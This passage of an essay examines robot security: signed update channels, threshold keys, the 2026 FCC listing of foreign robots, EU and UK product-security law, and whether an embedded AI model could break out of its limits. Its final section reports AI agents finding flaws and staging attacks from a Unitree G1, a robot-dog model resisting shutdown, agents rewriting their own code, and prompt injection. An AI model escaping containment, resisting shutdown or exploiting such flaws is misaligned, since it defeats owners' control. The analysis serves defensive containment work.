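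Locking a robot's software also hinders independent inspection. Researchers found the Go1's hidden tunnel and the G1's telemetry by examining the robots' software. A perfectly locked robot would keep out researchers as well as criminals, and its owner would have to rely on the maker's account of what it does.

Spot is a mild example of this. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* says the robot needs no internet access, but the company requires customers to periodically connect a tablet to the robot and then to the internet, which delivers diagnostic data. Customers can read the performance figures but not the service logs, which stay encrypted until Boston Dynamics' technicians examine them. A customer who keeps Spot off the network for security must therefore still send out a file that only the maker can open. Boston Dynamics responds partly with documentation. Its *Trends in Robotics*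 calls customers the best stewards of their own security and offers their IT staff material on how its robots are protected.

A maker can still let outsiders inspect its firmware without giving anyone the private key needed to sign modified versions. It can publish its source code and set up its tools so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file, a practice called reproducible building. Outsiders can then compare hashes to confirm that the signed firmware came from the code they have read. The maker can also record the hash of every version in a public log, and the device can refuse firmware that isn't listed. This would make it difficult for the maker to secretly send one customer a special version.

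Repair requires some way to run other software, and the usual proposal is owner-held keys. The device keeps its secure boot but lets the owner add a public key, and then it also accepts software the owner has signed. Many personal computers and some of Google's Pixel phones already allow this, though the phones display a warning at start-up when they run software signed with another key. A robot's owner could then remove unwanted telemetry and lock the robot again, so that strangers still couldn't replace its software.

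Makers object that owners lose keys and that a swindler can talk someone into approving a malicious program. If a machine can injure people, a bad change to its motion software also endangers visitors who never agreed to it. A maker could address some of these concerns by requiring its own signature on the motion controller and its force limits, and letting owners change the rest.

Owner-held keys could even improve containment. An owner could sign a version of the software without radio support, and a model on the robot could not replace it without the key. This works only if the private key stays off the robot and off any computer the robot can reach. The process for adding a new key needs the same protection. Many devices require a button press to prove that a person is present, but a humanoid with good hands could press the button itself.

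## Update control and the law: the US ban on new foreign robots and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A signature shows who made an update, but someone still has to decide when to send it, which robots receive it and whether their owners may refuse. Those decisions matter because the update channel is both the usual way to repair a robot and the quickest way to change every robot of the same kind at once.

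Only about half of the robot-specific flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database have a confirmed fix, and a fix does nothing until the robots install it. Makers can also use the update channel to withdraw a faulty model. If a maker discovers that its new movement model grips people's hands too hard, it can send the previous weights to every connected robot overnight. Rollback protection would reject the old package, so the maker has to reissue the old weights under a higher version number. An isolated robot keeps the faulty model until somebody updates it by hand.

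A bad update can spread fast. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. This was an accident, but a robot maker, or an intruder who controlled its update channel, could do something similar on purpose.

### A repair for 50,000 robots

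Two public designs make an update channel harder to abuse, and a manufacturer can combine ideas from both. The Update Framework (TUF) grew out of *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and Dingledine, 2010), which assumes that thieves will eventually get some signing keys. SUIT comes from the IETF and is meant for small devices. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues describe its architecture in *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (RFC 9019, 2021).

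TUF divides signing among four roles so that no single key can do everything. Makers choose how long each signed file stays valid, and the lifetimes below are examples.

| Role | What it signs | Where the maker keeps the key | Example lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all four roles | Offline, with several people | One year |
| Targets | The hash and size of each update file | Offline | Three months |
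| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current targets files | On a server or offline | One week |
| Timestamp | The hash of the newest snapshot | On a server | One day |

SUIT adds a manifest, a small signed file that describes the update. A repair for a fleet of 50,000 robots could then go as follows:

1. The maker's engineers build the new firmware and write its manifest, which gives the robot model it fits, its hash, a sequence number and the installation steps.
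2. Two of the three people who hold targets keys check the release and sign it.
3. The maker's server publishes a new snapshot and, every day, a new timestamp.
4. Each robot fetches the timestamp. If the newest one it can get has expired, somebody may be hiding updates from it, and it alerts the owner.
5. The robot checks the signatures, and refuses an update that is older than its current version or meant for another model.
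6. It downloads the firmware into spare storage and compares the hash. It installs the update only when it is sitting down with enough charge.
7. If the new version fails to start, the robot returns to the previous one.

This division limits what a thief can do with stolen keys. A thief with the timestamp key and control of the server could hide new updates until the current snapshot expired, a week at most in this example, but could not install their own software. If thieves stole enough targets keys to forge an update, the holders of the root keys could sign a new key list that excluded the stolen ones.

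The maker should also release the update in stages, perhaps to 500 robots first, then 5,000, then the rest. If a fault affects one robot in 200, the chance that it shows up at least once in the first group is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

For a fault that affects one robot in 5,000, the chance is only about 10%. Staging also won't reveal a fault that begins on a later date, whether by accident or design. And it slows urgent repairs, so a maker whose customers are already under attack may reasonably skip a stage.

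### Two keys out of three

Suppose each of three signing keys has a 5% chance of theft over some period, and the thefts are independent. If the robots accept an update with any two of the three signatures, a forger needs at least two keys. The chance of that is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%, against 5% for a single key. Requiring all three would be safer still against thieves, but keys also get lost. If each key has a separate 5% chance of loss, the choice looks like this:

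| Signatures required | A forger can sign | The maker can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring two out of three keys is the only rule in the table that improves on a single key in both columns. The last column matters nearly as much as the other because a maker that could no longer sign updates could not repair its robots remotely.

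The calculation assumes that each key is compromised independently, and that independence is easy to lose. Three keys give little more protection than one if they are kept in the same safe, stored on security devices with the same flaw, or held by three employees who all sign whatever their manager sends them. A 1% chance of an event that exposes all three keys together raises the overall risk from 0.7% to about 1.7%, and most of that risk comes from the one event.

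Attackers may be able to distribute a malicious update without stealing the signing keys. In 2020, intruders altered the software of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management tools, before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed the altered version. Requiring three signatures instead of one would have helped only if each key holder had checked the file against their own reproducible build before signing.

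A threshold also can't restrain a manufacturer unless someone else holds one of the keys. A SUIT manifest can carry several signatures, so a hospital with 20 robots could set them to require its own signature as well as the maker's. It could try each update on one robot before signing for the other 19. The maker couldn't remove this requirement with an ordinary update, because that update would need the hospital's signature too. The hospital still couldn't install altered software without the maker's signature. A household could do the same in principle, but approving updates in the maker's phone app would be a weak safeguard, since the maker writes the app.

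### Carrying an update to an isolated robot

A robot doesn't need a network connection to receive a signed update. RFC 9019 leaves the delivery method open and lists USB as one option. The owner can download the package on an ordinary computer, copy it to a USB stick and plug the stick into the robot, which checks the signature just as it would for a download. Neither the computer nor the stick has to be trustworthy, because the signature check would fail if the file were changed on either. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used the same principle for the signed data package on their isolated Raspberry Pi.

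A timestamp that expires after a day is useless if the stick takes a week to arrive, so the package needs one that lasts longer, and the robot has to rely more on the sequence number to refuse old versions. The robot also can't tell when somebody is withholding updates, so the owner has to check for new ones on a computer that is online.

The stick can also carry malware. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, could spread by USB stick and reached industrial machines in Iran that had no internet connection. A robot should therefore read only update packages from its USB port. If a model inside the robot could write data to the stick, the owner would carry that data back to an online computer. A write-once disc, or a stick whose hardware blocks writing, prevents this.

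This is a small chore for a laboratory with a dozen robots. Households are less likely to keep it up, and they can't start unless the maker offers updates as files.

### The FCC's ban on new foreign robots

The US government acted on its distrust of foreign robot makers on 28 July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and devices on the list can't get it.

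A group of security agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a formal determination on 27 July, and the law then required the FCC to update the list. The FCC did not assess the risk itself. Congress had created this mechanism in 2019 with telecommunications companies such as Huawei in mind. The FCC added foreign drones to the list in December 2025 and foreign home routers in March 2026.

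Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives the definition in full. A robot counts as an advanced robotic device if it

- can move or navigate on the ground;
- operates at a distance from a human, on commands or in response to its sensors;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock; and
- contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote control.

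The software may run on the robot or on a server, and the definition expressly includes AI model weights. It excludes road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums and lawn mowers can qualify. A talking toy that can't move around does not qualify, regardless of how much it records.

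All four conditions have to hold, so a robot with no network connection falls outside the definition wherever it was made. Excluding robots with slow connections makes less sense, because a stranger could still steer one. The G1's telemetry to its main server averaged 2.5 kilobits a second, and steering commands need little more than that. The threshold is high enough to exclude robots that can't send good video but could still be steered remotely.

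A robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The maker's nationality doesn't matter, so an American company that builds its robots abroad needs an exemption, while a Chinese company with a factory in Ohio might not.

The origin of the software doesn't matter to this test either. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that coverage depends only on the hardware, even though the definition mentions model weights. The rule is about remote control, yet a company could assemble a robot in the United States from mostly American parts, load it with a foreign model, let a foreign company hold the update key, and stay off the list.

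### The reasons behind it

The determination warns that foreign governments or criminals could use robots' data to spy on Americans or could take over the robots. ClearanceJobs' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Made Robots Over Security Risks* (2026) quotes a further concern that foreign suppliers increase the risk that "vulnerabilities remain unaddressed, updates are withheld, or functionality is altered". Whoever controls a robot's updates could therefore withhold needed repairs or make unwanted changes.

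The evidence includes three incidents that closely resemble cases described earlier. According to Sidley, one is a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and maps from thousands of household robots, which fits the DJI Romo. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* describes the other two: a flaw that let intruders take over humanoids and look for more robots nearby, which fits Unitree's Bluetooth flaw, and an apparent backdoor in Chinese robot dogs, which fits the Go1's tunnel. The determination also cites foreign laws that forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws.

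These incidents support a narrower rule than the one the government adopted. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026) observes that the evidence is overwhelmingly about China, while the rule applies to production in every foreign country. Some of the flaws also had little to do with where the robots were built. A permission on a cloud server exposed the Shark vacuums, and the same permission would have exposed vacuums built in the United States just as much.

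### Exemptions and existing models

A maker can ask for conditional approval, which only the Department of War (the Defense Department) can grant. Applications are due by 1 January 2028. The maker has to disclose its owners, its directors' nationalities, the origin of every component and of the onboard software, and who is responsible for software updates. It also has to submit a plan and timeline for manufacturing in the United States, with figures for hiring, floor space and investment. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the department has no deadline to decide and that makers cannot appeal its decision.

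Neither Steptoe nor Squire Patton Boggs lists a security test of the robot in its summary of the application. Squire Patton Boggs says the process "bears little resemblance to a product certification". Approval may therefore be better evidence of a maker's ownership and investment plans than of whether its message broker checks who owns which robot.

The first approvals came on 9 September, for four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel also received a waiver for foreign-made factory robots. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs in July that no Chinese manufacturer had won approval for a drone or a router, and that he expected the same for robots.

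The ban applies only to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may keep importing and selling models the agency has already authorised, owners may keep using them, and the ban doesn't affect federal agencies' purchases. Alden says in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* that the Unitree G1 is still on sale. Americans can therefore buy a G1, whose flaws are public, but not a safer successor unless its maker gets an exemption.

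### Distrusting a maker and needing its repairs

Sidley notes that without an exception, the listing would have prevented makers from issuing even security patches for robots authorised before 28 July. Under a rule the FCC adopted in October 2025, the makers of listed devices may not use the normal procedure for changing already authorised equipment, and that procedure covers software.

The FCC had already faced this problem with drones and routers. It listed foreign drones on 22 December 2025 but didn't waive the restriction on their updates until 21 January 2026. For routers, it issued the waiver on the day of the listing. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026) reports that both waivers were due to end in early 2027, but the FCC extended them in May 2026 to at least 1 January 2029. The law firm Pillsbury says the extension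 gives the agency time to consider a permanent rule.

The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) appeared with the ban on new foreign robots. Until at least 1 January 2029, it lets makers update the software and firmware of already authorised robots if the updates "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". Such updates include security patches and changes that keep a robot working with new operating systems. The notice does not address whether a new AI model that gives the robot new abilities would qualify.

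The government considers these makers too risky to sell new models, but the waiver lets them keep changing the software on every robot they have already sold. The FCC notes that the simpler class of changes generally requires no filing. A maker could use the waiver to send the kind of hostile update that the determination warns about. The waiver is still sensible, because forbidding all updates would have been worse for most owners, leaving known flaws open for anyone to exploit.

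The waiver doesn't cover hardware changes, which could block some of the more useful containment measures, such as a switch that physically disconnects a robot's radios or a new security chip to replace one with a flaw in its permanent memory. A maker that wanted to add either to an existing foreign-made model would probably need conditional approval.

Supporters of the ban argue that it is cheaper to act now than to replace millions of robots later. Alden compares the situation to that of foreign telecommunications equipment, which was already deeply embedded when the US government turned against it. He also argues that requiring companies to keep data in the United States would not be enough, since that would cover telemetry but not withheld updates, remote deactivation or hijacking. The iLife vacuum is a small example of why he is right, since storing its maps in California would not have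 stopped the command that shut it down.

Some of the praise came from companies that stand to gain from the ban. The FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) includes a statement from Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, whose Spot competes with much cheaper Chinese robot dogs. Alden openly welcomes the ban as industrial policy. Companies with a commercial interest in the ban may still be right about it, but their support is weak evidence about security.

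Critics told ClearanceJobs that the government had intervened at the wrong point. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, said that robots already in American networks depend on the same firmware updates and allow the same remote access as new ones. Without a plan for those robots, he said, the ban is "a procurement policy dressed up as a security measure". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security thought singling out robots was arbitrary, because anything with software has flaws. Matt Wyckhouse of Finite State supported the ban but wanted the government to test the devices as well. He thought country of origin was useful when nobody can establish where the software came from, but that only examining a device shows whether it is secure.

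Wyckhouse's position seems the strongest. The country of production helps show which government could pressure a factory, which testing can't determine. Krell pointed out that somebody could alter a single unit after inspectors had approved a sample. But a test would have found the shared keys on Unitree's robots and the missing ownership check at SharkNinja, and a rule about the origin of parts would not.

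China's Foreign Ministry called the ban protectionism that would hurt American companies and consumers, according to PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms* reports that the ban puts pressure on American robot makers too. Many researchers objected because they rely on Unitree's humanoids. Alden replies that a company or university can still import up to 4,000 units of a robot model for testing and development, although the FCC has proposed cutting that to 40. Even under the lower limit, new foreign robots would keep arriving in laboratories, where people are most likely to run experimental AI models on them.

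The longer-term problem is whether updates will still be legal in 2029. Squire Patton Boggs says the FCC has tied the waiver to a rule-making process that hasn't begun. Someone who buys an authorised foreign robot in December 2026 can count on legal updates for only about two years, which is short for a machine that costs thousands of dollars.

### The EU's approach

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, takes almost the opposite approach and applies to nearly all products with software and a data connection, wherever they are made. It exempts cars, medical devices and some other products that have their own rules. It also covers remote services that a product needs to work, if the product's maker designed them or had them designed. These services would normally include a robot vacuum's message broker, where many of the worst flaws were.

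The Act treats updates as part of the product:

- Makers must be able to fix flaws through security updates, must distribute them securely and without delay, and must normally provide them free of charge.
- Where appropriate, security updates install automatically by default, but owners can opt out or postpone them.
- Where technically feasible, makers must separate security updates from updates that add features.
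- Makers must handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. A product that people will use for longer needs longer support.
- Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later.

Separating security updates from feature updates could ease the conflict between fixing a robot's flaws and keeping control of it. An owner could accept a fix for a Bluetooth flaw without also accepting a new language model or extra telemetry. The ten-year rule should help people who keep a robot offline and update it rarely, though the Act doesn't require makers to offer updates as files that owners can transfer on a USB stick.

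The Act may also treat an update as a "substantial modification" if it changes a product's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the security requirements. The modified product must then meet the rules again. An over-the-air update that turned a vacuum into a talking household assistant might well qualify.

Makers must also report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reporting rules would not necessarily have forced SharkNinja to act sooner, since there is no public evidence that attackers had used its flaw. The relevant duty would be to fix flaws without delay, which the Act does not define as a number of days.

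The timetable lists these rules alongside others that affect robots. The Cyber Resilience Act's dates come from the text the EU adopted in 2024. The other dates come from *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which uses the EU's consolidated texts, including the 2026 changes to the AI Act.

| Date | EU law | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents, including in products already on the market |
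| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Most safety rules for machines, including many robots |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI in listed uses |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Security requirements, updates and support periods for new products |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

A robot sold in Europe in late 2026 therefore falls under the reporting duty but not yet under the five-year support rule. A maker that puts a long-lasting robot on the European market at the end of 2027 will have to provide security updates for it until at least the end of 2032. In the United States, by contrast, the maker of an already authorised foreign robot has clear permission to send updates only until the start of 2029.

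A rule requiring support cannot make a bankrupt company write patches. The Act requires a maker that is closing down to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers. Moxie's owners got a warning, but their robots kept working because of the last update.

### The UK's shorter list

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied to consumer devices since 29 April 2024 and requires much less. Makers may not give all their devices the same default password, must publish a contact for people who find flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates. The Act sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by publishing a very short one.

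The password rule responds directly to botnets such as Mirai. It would do little about permission faults at a message broker, such as DJI's.

### Whether any rule limits an embedded model

These laws deal mainly with outsiders and manufacturers. The table shows what each law does about the three parties who might misuse a robot.

| Rule | Outside attacker | Manufacturer | Embedded model |
|---|---|---|---|
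| FCC listing | No security standard for robots | Keeps out new foreign-made models without approval; leaves updates to old ones open | Mentions model weights, but only to define a robot |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Requires access control, secure updates and repairs | Requires support and lets owners decline automatic updates; the maker still signs them | Indirect: makers must limit points of attack and protect programs from unauthorised changes |
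| UK product security law | Bans shared default passwords | Must publish a support period | Nothing |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Requires protection of safety controls against tampering | Requires safety assessment before sale | Limits a machine's task and movement space |

None of these rules specifies which servers, household devices or radios a model inside a robot may use. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest for network connections, because a maker that removed unnecessary ones to keep intruders out would also leave the model with fewer. But the model could still use any connection the maker considers necessary, such as the one to its broker.

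The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring physical containment. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) compares American, British and EU rules with the risks of AI systems with bodies, and quotes the regulation's requirement that such a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". A factory robot has an obvious movement space, and a fence or a separate safety controller can enforce it whatever the model does, which is containment in the strict sense. For a humanoid that cooks, tidies and answers the door, the defined task might be "housework" and the movement space the entire home, so the rule would exclude very little.

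Perlo and colleagues find that nobody has worked out how to certify robots with so much freedom. Laboratories that test locks and materials are not equipped to judge a robot's AI, few benchmarks exist for its behaviour, and it's unclear which regulator should be responsible. Over-the-air updates make certification harder because the model in use may no longer be the one that was tested. Liu writes that improvements may spread through software updates faster than institutions can adjust, and he considers this lag a deeper problem than job losses.

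Monitoring after sale is just as unsettled. The Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct a machine at all times to keep it safe. Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means adjusting a robot's actions as it moves, sending it a new model over the air, or something else, and whether the owner, the government or a private body should do it. If "correct" came to mean a remote update, a robot with no connection might break the rule, and the law would then require a channel that a cautious owner wants to close. An update carried to the robot by hand could meet the requirement and keep the robot offline, if regulators accepted the delay.

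They suggest that regulators could confine robots to approved settings, perhaps using remote identification like that of drones, which broadcast their identity and location. Remote identification creates a similar conflict, because a robot that has to broadcast its identity can't turn off all its radios. A separate transmitter that can't receive signals and that the robot's main computers can't control would avoid most of the problem.

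They also want clearer rules on liability, including whether a maker should be liable for harm when it has a new model but doesn't release a safety-relevant update. Holding makers liable in such cases would encourage repairs, but it would also give them a reason to keep every robot connected and to make updates hard to refuse, unless the law protected makers whose customers had deliberately taken their robots offline.

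## AI agents as the intruder: does the security record carry over to the model itself?

The new laws say little about the model inside a robot. The security record doesn't say much about it either, because the known intruders were nearly all people. One way to fill the gap is to argue from the flaws in devices:

1. Robots and household devices have many flaws that someone can exploit over a network.
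2. Capable AI models can find software flaws.
3. So a capable model running on such a device could get past the limits its owner has set.

The evidence for the first two statements is good. The conclusion also depends on what the model can do on the device and whether it would try, and there is much less evidence about either.

### Flaws that help somebody already inside

Researchers had classified more than 1,000 flaws in robots by 2020, according to Mayoral-Vilches. Attackers can exploit most of the flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's newer database without touching the robot. But many of these flaws are ways into a robot, and an embedded model is already inside. For example, a camera feed without a password is a serious problem if a stranger finds it, but it gives no new access to a model that already receives the feed.

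Other flaws are more useful to a program already running on the device. *Cybersecurity AI*, the March 2026 paper on consumer robots, describes a robot lawnmower made by Hookii. Every mower stored the same credentials for the maker's message broker. As with the Shark certificate, a program with access to the device's files would have had these credentials from the start. The broker was also badly protected, and the researchers confirmed that they could have sent commands to any of the 267 mowers connected at the time. The mower also had its own mobile connection, so a block at the home router would not have cut it off from the broker.

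The first statement therefore applies only partly to the model itself. The flaws that matter most when the model is the intruder are shared credentials, weak separation between the programs on a robot, and neighbouring devices that accept commands from anyone on the same network. All three have turned up repeatedly in Unitree's robots, robot vacuums and ordinary household devices.

### How well AI models find flaws

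The most informative test comes from Anthropic's December 2026 study of logic bugs, which don't make a program crash. As Pogorelec describes the design, the researchers chose 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the rest were in software for handling images or compressing data. The researchers gave the company's model Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix, but not the fix itself.

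The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. It got credit for a bug if one of those inputs produced a different result in the faulty and repaired versions. In half of the trials, the researchers also told it which rule the program was supposed to follow. They compared four methods:

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review, in which the model investigates the code as it sees fit | 11 | 20 |
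| Informal proof, in which the model tries to show that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing, in which software tries large numbers of inputs, with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, in which software works out which inputs lead to which results | 0 | 2 |

The model identified 13 of the bugs while reading the code, but the software confirmed only two, so the symbolic execution result understates what the model found.

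The researchers ran each method three times per bug and counted a bug as found if any run succeeded. The 11 bugs found without the rule could therefore mean anywhere from 11 to 33 successes in 63 runs, a single-attempt success rate of 17% to 52%. The single-attempt rate matters little for a model that can keep trying, and a model on a device that runs all day has plenty of time for a second and third attempt.

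Newer models did much better. With code review and no hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Since the bugs were already public, the models' training data might have included descriptions of some of them. That can't explain the undisclosed bugs Anthropic found in a separate round, in the Caliptra chip design, macOS, the Rust compiler and Linux's eBPF verifier.

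The eBPF result shows that barriers contain bugs too. eBPF lets Linux run small, fast filtering programs, and its verifier checks that each program is safe before it runs. The experimental filter for home gateways described earlier is built on eBPF. A flaw in the verifier would presumably help only someone who could already load a program onto the gateway, so it would not by itself let a robot's traffic through.

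Anthropic's test was easier in two ways than the task a model on a robot would face. The model had the source code, whereas robots mostly carry compiled programs, which are harder to read. It also only had to make a program give a wrong result, which is much less than taking control of a machine. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes earlier tests of that further step. Anthropic's model was about 90 times as successful as its predecessor at turning crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, but every trial began with a crash that someone had already found, and the testers had removed several of the browser's defences. In another case, Anthropic turned a known flaw in Linux into full control of a computer in less than a day, for under $2,000 in computing costs. The Linux result is more relevant here because many robots run Linux.

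The evidence from actual robots comes from *Cybersecurity AI*. Alias Robotics gave the names of three products to its security agent, which uses a language model to plan and carry out tests: the Hookii mower, a powered exoskeleton for walkers and a window-cleaning robot. The paper counts 38 flaws across the three and rates 30 of them as high or critical. It estimates that the agent worked three to five times as fast as human experts, though it acknowledges that the times are approximate and not controlled measurements. People guided the agent throughout and stepped in when a test reached a maker's cloud servers. Two of the exoskeleton flaws were not confirmed with a working test.

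Alias Robotics sells this kind of software, and three products are too few to support the paper's claim that AI has "fundamentally disrupted" robot security. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton without the agent and got similar results in about five hours, which suggests the flaws were easy to find by any method. The paper itself says they "do not represent sophisticated attack vectors". This is bad for containment, because a model far less capable than Claude Mythos 5 could find flaws like these.

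Repairs are also falling behind. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs* reports that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had told open-source developers about 1,596 flaws its model had found, and the developers had fixed 97 (6%). Outside security firms had checked 1,900 of the model's findings and judged 1,726 to be real, so false alarms explain little of the backlog.

### The agent on a Unitree G1

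In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches reported a test closer to the case of a model acting from inside a robot. Alias Robotics installed its security agent on a Unitree G1 humanoid and directed it at Unitree's cloud services. The agent mapped the robot's connections, looked for weaknesses and prepared an attack. The researchers did not let it carry out the attack, and Mayoral-Vilches writes that nobody tampered with any system.

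The report presents this as proof that humanoids can be "active cyber combatants". The implications for containment depend on where the language model ran, because an agent has two parts, a framework and a language model. The framework is ordinary software that runs commands, keeps notes and passes the results to the model, which chooses what to do next. The short paper on the G1, also called *Cybersecurity AI*, says the researchers installed the framework on the robot's own processor. The full report adds that the processor and 8 GB of memory were enough to run such frameworks, but its account of the test doesn't name a language model or say where one ran.

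Other evidence suggests that the model ran on a remote server:

- Alias Robotics' *Penetration Testing the Unitree G1*, the company's case study of the work, names the model as alias1. It puts the time at 27 minutes and the cost at €3.45, which looks like a charge for using a remote model.
- Alias Robotics hosts alias1 exclusively in data centres in the European Union, and set-up instructions from Alias Robotics have customers connect to it with a subscription key.
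- The telemetry that Mayoral-Vilches captured from the G1 shows 3.1 GB of its 8.3 GB of memory in use. The remaining 5 GB could hold only a small compressed model.

The case study doesn't match the report perfectly. Alias Robotics' *The intelligence behind automated security* dates alias1 to October 2025, a month after the report, so the case study may describe a later run or an early version of the model. Remote operation is still the much more likely interpretation.

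If so, disconnecting the G1 from the network would have stopped the agent by cutting it off from both its language model, alias1, and its target. An allow-list that permitted only Unitree's servers would have blocked alias1 but left the target within reach. If the language model had been on the robot, the same list would have stopped neither the planning nor the attack.

The test therefore shows that an AI agent can use a robot as a base and exploit its network position and stored credentials. It doesn't show that a G1 can hold a model capable of doing this work. The agent also didn't decide to attack anyone on its own, because people had given it that job.

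AI agents may not always need a remote server. A later Alias model scored 71.3% on a set of 24 hacking challenges, compared with 62.5% for alias1, and Alias Robotics says the later model fits on a workstation and can run without an outside connection. A workstation usually has far more memory than a G1's main computer, but so do some newer robot boards.

### What the conclusion needs

For a model to exceed its limits, several things have to happen together. The chance can be written as

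P(exceeds limits) = P(tries) × P(can act) × P(finds a usable flaw) × P(gets past the outer barriers),

where each term assumes that the ones before it have happened. "Can act" means that the model's output can somehow run commands or change files on the device. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these terms, but the formula shows where the evidence lies. Counts of robot flaws and tests such as Anthropic's mainly inform the third term, and the isolation cases inform the fourth. If either of the first two terms is close to zero, a robot full of flaws may still be safe from its own model.

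There is a little direct evidence on whether a model would try to act as an intruder. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes resisted being shut down. But a model doesn't need aims of its own to do something its owner never approved. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider uses the model's access for their own ends, so it would be a mistake to separate the threat from outsiders too strictly from the threat from the model.

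Whether a robot's model can act as an intruder depends on how the maker has connected it. A model that only controls movement can't issue network commands directly, which is a strong objection to treating every embedded model as a possible intruder. But many robots also carry a language model for conversation or planning, and makers have good reasons to let it start programs, look things up and contact other appliances. On Unitree's robots, people gained root access by manipulating the conversational model. The objection could still hold if the maker limited the language model to a short, fixed list of requests, checked by a separate program that the model can't alter.

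Another reason for doubt is that embedded models are much weaker than the ones in Anthropic's test. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that models small enough for a single graphics processor follow instructions less reliably, lose track of long tasks, fail to recall earlier findings when they need them and write code with errors. The paper nevertheless found that an AI agent using a model of this size could spread by itself through an isolated test network. The agent's processor had 80 GB of memory, about ten times as much as the G1's main computer, so the result doesn't transfer to most of today's home robots, though it is harder to dismiss for a machine with 128 GB.

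Some evidence suggests that even smaller models can recognise serious flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, gave a range of smaller models the code in which Anthropic's model had found bugs. Some recognised a bug in FreeBSD, an operating system. They had a large advantage because Fort had already picked out the relevant code. A model searching a whole robot would have to find the right place by itself.

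The same gap appears in Anthropic's results, where knowing the rule raised the number of bugs found from 11 to 20. A hint can make up for a good deal of ability, and published security advisories contain many hints. This is a problem even for a robot that has never been online. If its owner installs a newer language model without repairing an old flaw in the robot, the model's training data may describe that flaw. An owner who updates the model by hand should therefore update the firmware at the same time.

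The last objection is that none of the robot, vacuum, camera or TV-box incidents described so far involved an embedded model leaving a consumer device on its own. This deserves some weight, particularly against claims that the danger is already widespread. But few consumer devices yet carry a model that could do it, so there have been few opportunities. An owner might also fail to notice, because traffic from a misbehaving model could look much like traffic from a hijacked device. The lack of public attacks on humanoids was similarly weak evidence that they were secure in September 2025, when researchers published a flaw that exposed most of Unitree's range.

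These points support a narrower conclusion than the original one. A language model that can run commands on a poorly secured robot could probably exceed limits that depend on the robot's own software, if it tried and was capable enough. The security record gives little reason to expect the same from a small movement model, or from a remote model after somebody cuts its connection.

### Limits that the model can't change

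Guan and colleagues also had to contain their own agent. They adopted a single rule: "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach." A privilege domain is a part of a system with its own level of control, such as a separate computer. They reasoned that because the agent had several times changed its own code after a failed attempt, it could also have changed any safeguard stored beside that code.

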